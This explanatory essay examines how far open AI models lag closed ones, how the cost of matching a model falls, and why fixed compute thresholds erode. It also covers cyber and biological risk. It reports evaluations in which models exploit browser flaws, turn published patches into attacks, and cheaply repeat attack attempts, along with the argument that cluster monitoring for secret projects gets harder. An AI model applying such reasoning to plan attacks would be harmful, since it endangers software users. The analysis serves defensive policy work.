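Estimates of how far a model lags can differ by several months depending on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 60 per cent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch warns that its reliance on public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier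 than they are.

A model can also be ahead in one skill and well behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, or building the part of a website or program that users see. That ranking is based on which results people preferred. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* adds that K3 solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. A week after the Axios article, the British and American testers found K3 well below the frontier in cyberattacks, so the article's headline was misleading about hacking.

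The lag also depends on the date of measurement. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was 3.4 months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. If no better open model appeared before K3's weights came out on 27 July, the lag had grown to about 4.7 months by 26 July. Epoch's daily average includes this growth between releases, which a release-day comparison leaves out.

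Nearly all these comparisons also omit the leading companies' unreleased models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, describes three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model available to customers. Only the gap between released models matters to a criminal choosing whether to download a model or pay for one, but a government worried about what a rival laboratory can do in secret would also need to know about the internal models.

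Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the six-month gap had held for several years and would probably continue. Six months is a reasonable round figure for 2026, when estimates ran from about three to eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also gave six months as the most likely figure, with a minimum of four. The claim that the gap had held at six months in earlier years is weaker. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, but Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In cyber security, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders planning for a particular attack should use the lag for that kind of attack and allow for it to be shorter next time.

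### The falling cost of an equal model

The cost of matching a released model falls even if nobody copies its weights. If a model takes *C*₀ operations to train today, then at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer who wants to match it after *t* years needs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 6^*t*

The compute required halves about every 4.6 months (ln 2 / ln 6 years). The table starts with a model that took 10²⁶ operations. It assumes H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent. The last column assumes 760 chips, which is about the threshold in the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

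| Years later | Operations to match it | Rental cost | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About $140 million | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About $23 million | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About $4 million | 3½ months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | About $640,000 | 2½ weeks |

A chip control that makes a training run hopeless today might delay the same result by only a few months if the developer starts two years later. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, and it doesn't by itself improve the developer's rank among other developers.

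The costs in the table cover only the final training run, which is often a small part of what a developer spends. The half-life would be about seven and a half months if efficiency only tripled each year, and three months if it rose sixteenfold.

The bottom rows may be too optimistic for a small developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, dividing a model into experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Someone training a small model would then get less than the full sixfold gain, and the cost of matching an old frontier model would fall more slowly than in the table.

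Models with similar scores can differ in training compute by much more than the yearly trend predicts. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that a DeepSeek model released three months later reached almost the same index score with 4 × 10²⁴. That is about an eighth of the compute, whereas the sixfold trend predicts a saving of only about a third in three months. Some developers are more efficient than others, and followers can learn from what the leaders have done. The two models may also differ in abilities that the index doesn't test.

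### What happens to fixed compute thresholds

As training becomes more efficient, a threshold set in training operations gradually stops covering the level of ability it was chosen to cover. The abandoned American rule on closed weights set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in January 2025. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could have reached the same ability with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by December 2026. A government could lower the threshold every year, but it would have to examine many more models. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ would have covered gpt-oss-120b, a fairly modest open model that OpenAI published in 2025.

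Training-compute thresholds can also treat models of nearly equal ability differently. Epoch gives xAI's Grok 4 an index score of 147.4 and a highly uncertain estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ training operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, released about five months later, scored 146.5 with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, the only one of the two that anyone could download.

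Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train makes the problem more urgent, because some of those models advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low because later training was left out. backslashN thinks this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would make better training methods public, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, a secret project would be easier to hide, and the agreement would have less time before such projects caught up.

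Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, so a developer would still need around 10²⁶ operations to match it. If he is right, a threshold at that level would still cover an attempt to match Anthropic's best model of June 2026, but probably not an attempt made a year later. Anthropic has not published the compute used for each model.

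Governments could instead set a limit on what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. A more efficient training method would help a developer stay under a compute threshold, but it would lower the loss and so count towards this kind of limit. However, pre-training loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Tests would still be needed to find dangerous abilities that the loss doesn't reveal.

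### Cyberattacks and patching

A model's rank matters a great deal in cyber security because defenders can use newer models to find flaws before attackers do. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Defenders with the better models could repair many of the flaws that K3 can exploit, as well as some that it can't. This is why AISI, like Toner, treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare.

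Old models can still attack software that nobody has repaired. Suppose a million computers have a flaw, and each month half of those still vulnerable receive the repair. After six months, about 16,000 are still vulnerable. K3 would be as skilled as at the start but would have far fewer targets. Some industrial equipment never receives updates, so the danger an old model poses to its owners does not decline over time.

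Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Anyone who compares the old and new code can see what was wrong, and some users won't yet have the update. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. It did this although it was months behind the frontier in cyber ability. Software makers can protect users by shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it, but not by waiting for better models to replace GLM-5.3.

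Low prices let attackers make up for some of a model's weakness by trying more often. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, while the same number of tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt at a network had a one-in-ten chance of success, as K3's did in the joint British and American test, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the first few failures, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms.

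### Biological attacks and slow defences

In biology, a better model does much less to make an old one harmless, and Amodei expects defences there to take years. A released model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus could probably still do so after ten better models had overtaken it.

Current models already have some of the relevant knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory procedures and helping to solve problems in the laboratory. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, and neither result shows that a novice could carry out an attack with a model's help. But if tests did show that a released model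 could give a novice that ability, there would be little reason to expect the model's usefulness for an attack to fade.

The most useful defences are therefore ones that work against both old and new models, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA orders. Someone with a five-year-old model would face the same check as someone with the latest one, at least when ordering DNA from a company that screens its customers.

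The cost of training an equivalent model limits how long private weights can protect people while they build defences. If a dangerous ability first required 10²⁶ operations, secrecy and scarce chips might keep it from small groups for two or three years. By the third year, the final training run might cost less than a million dollars, and a well-funded group could pay for it even if Davidson's objection raised that estimate tenfold. Publishing the weights on the first day would give up those years, which may be about as long as it takes to prepare a vaccine factory or a system for screening DNA orders.
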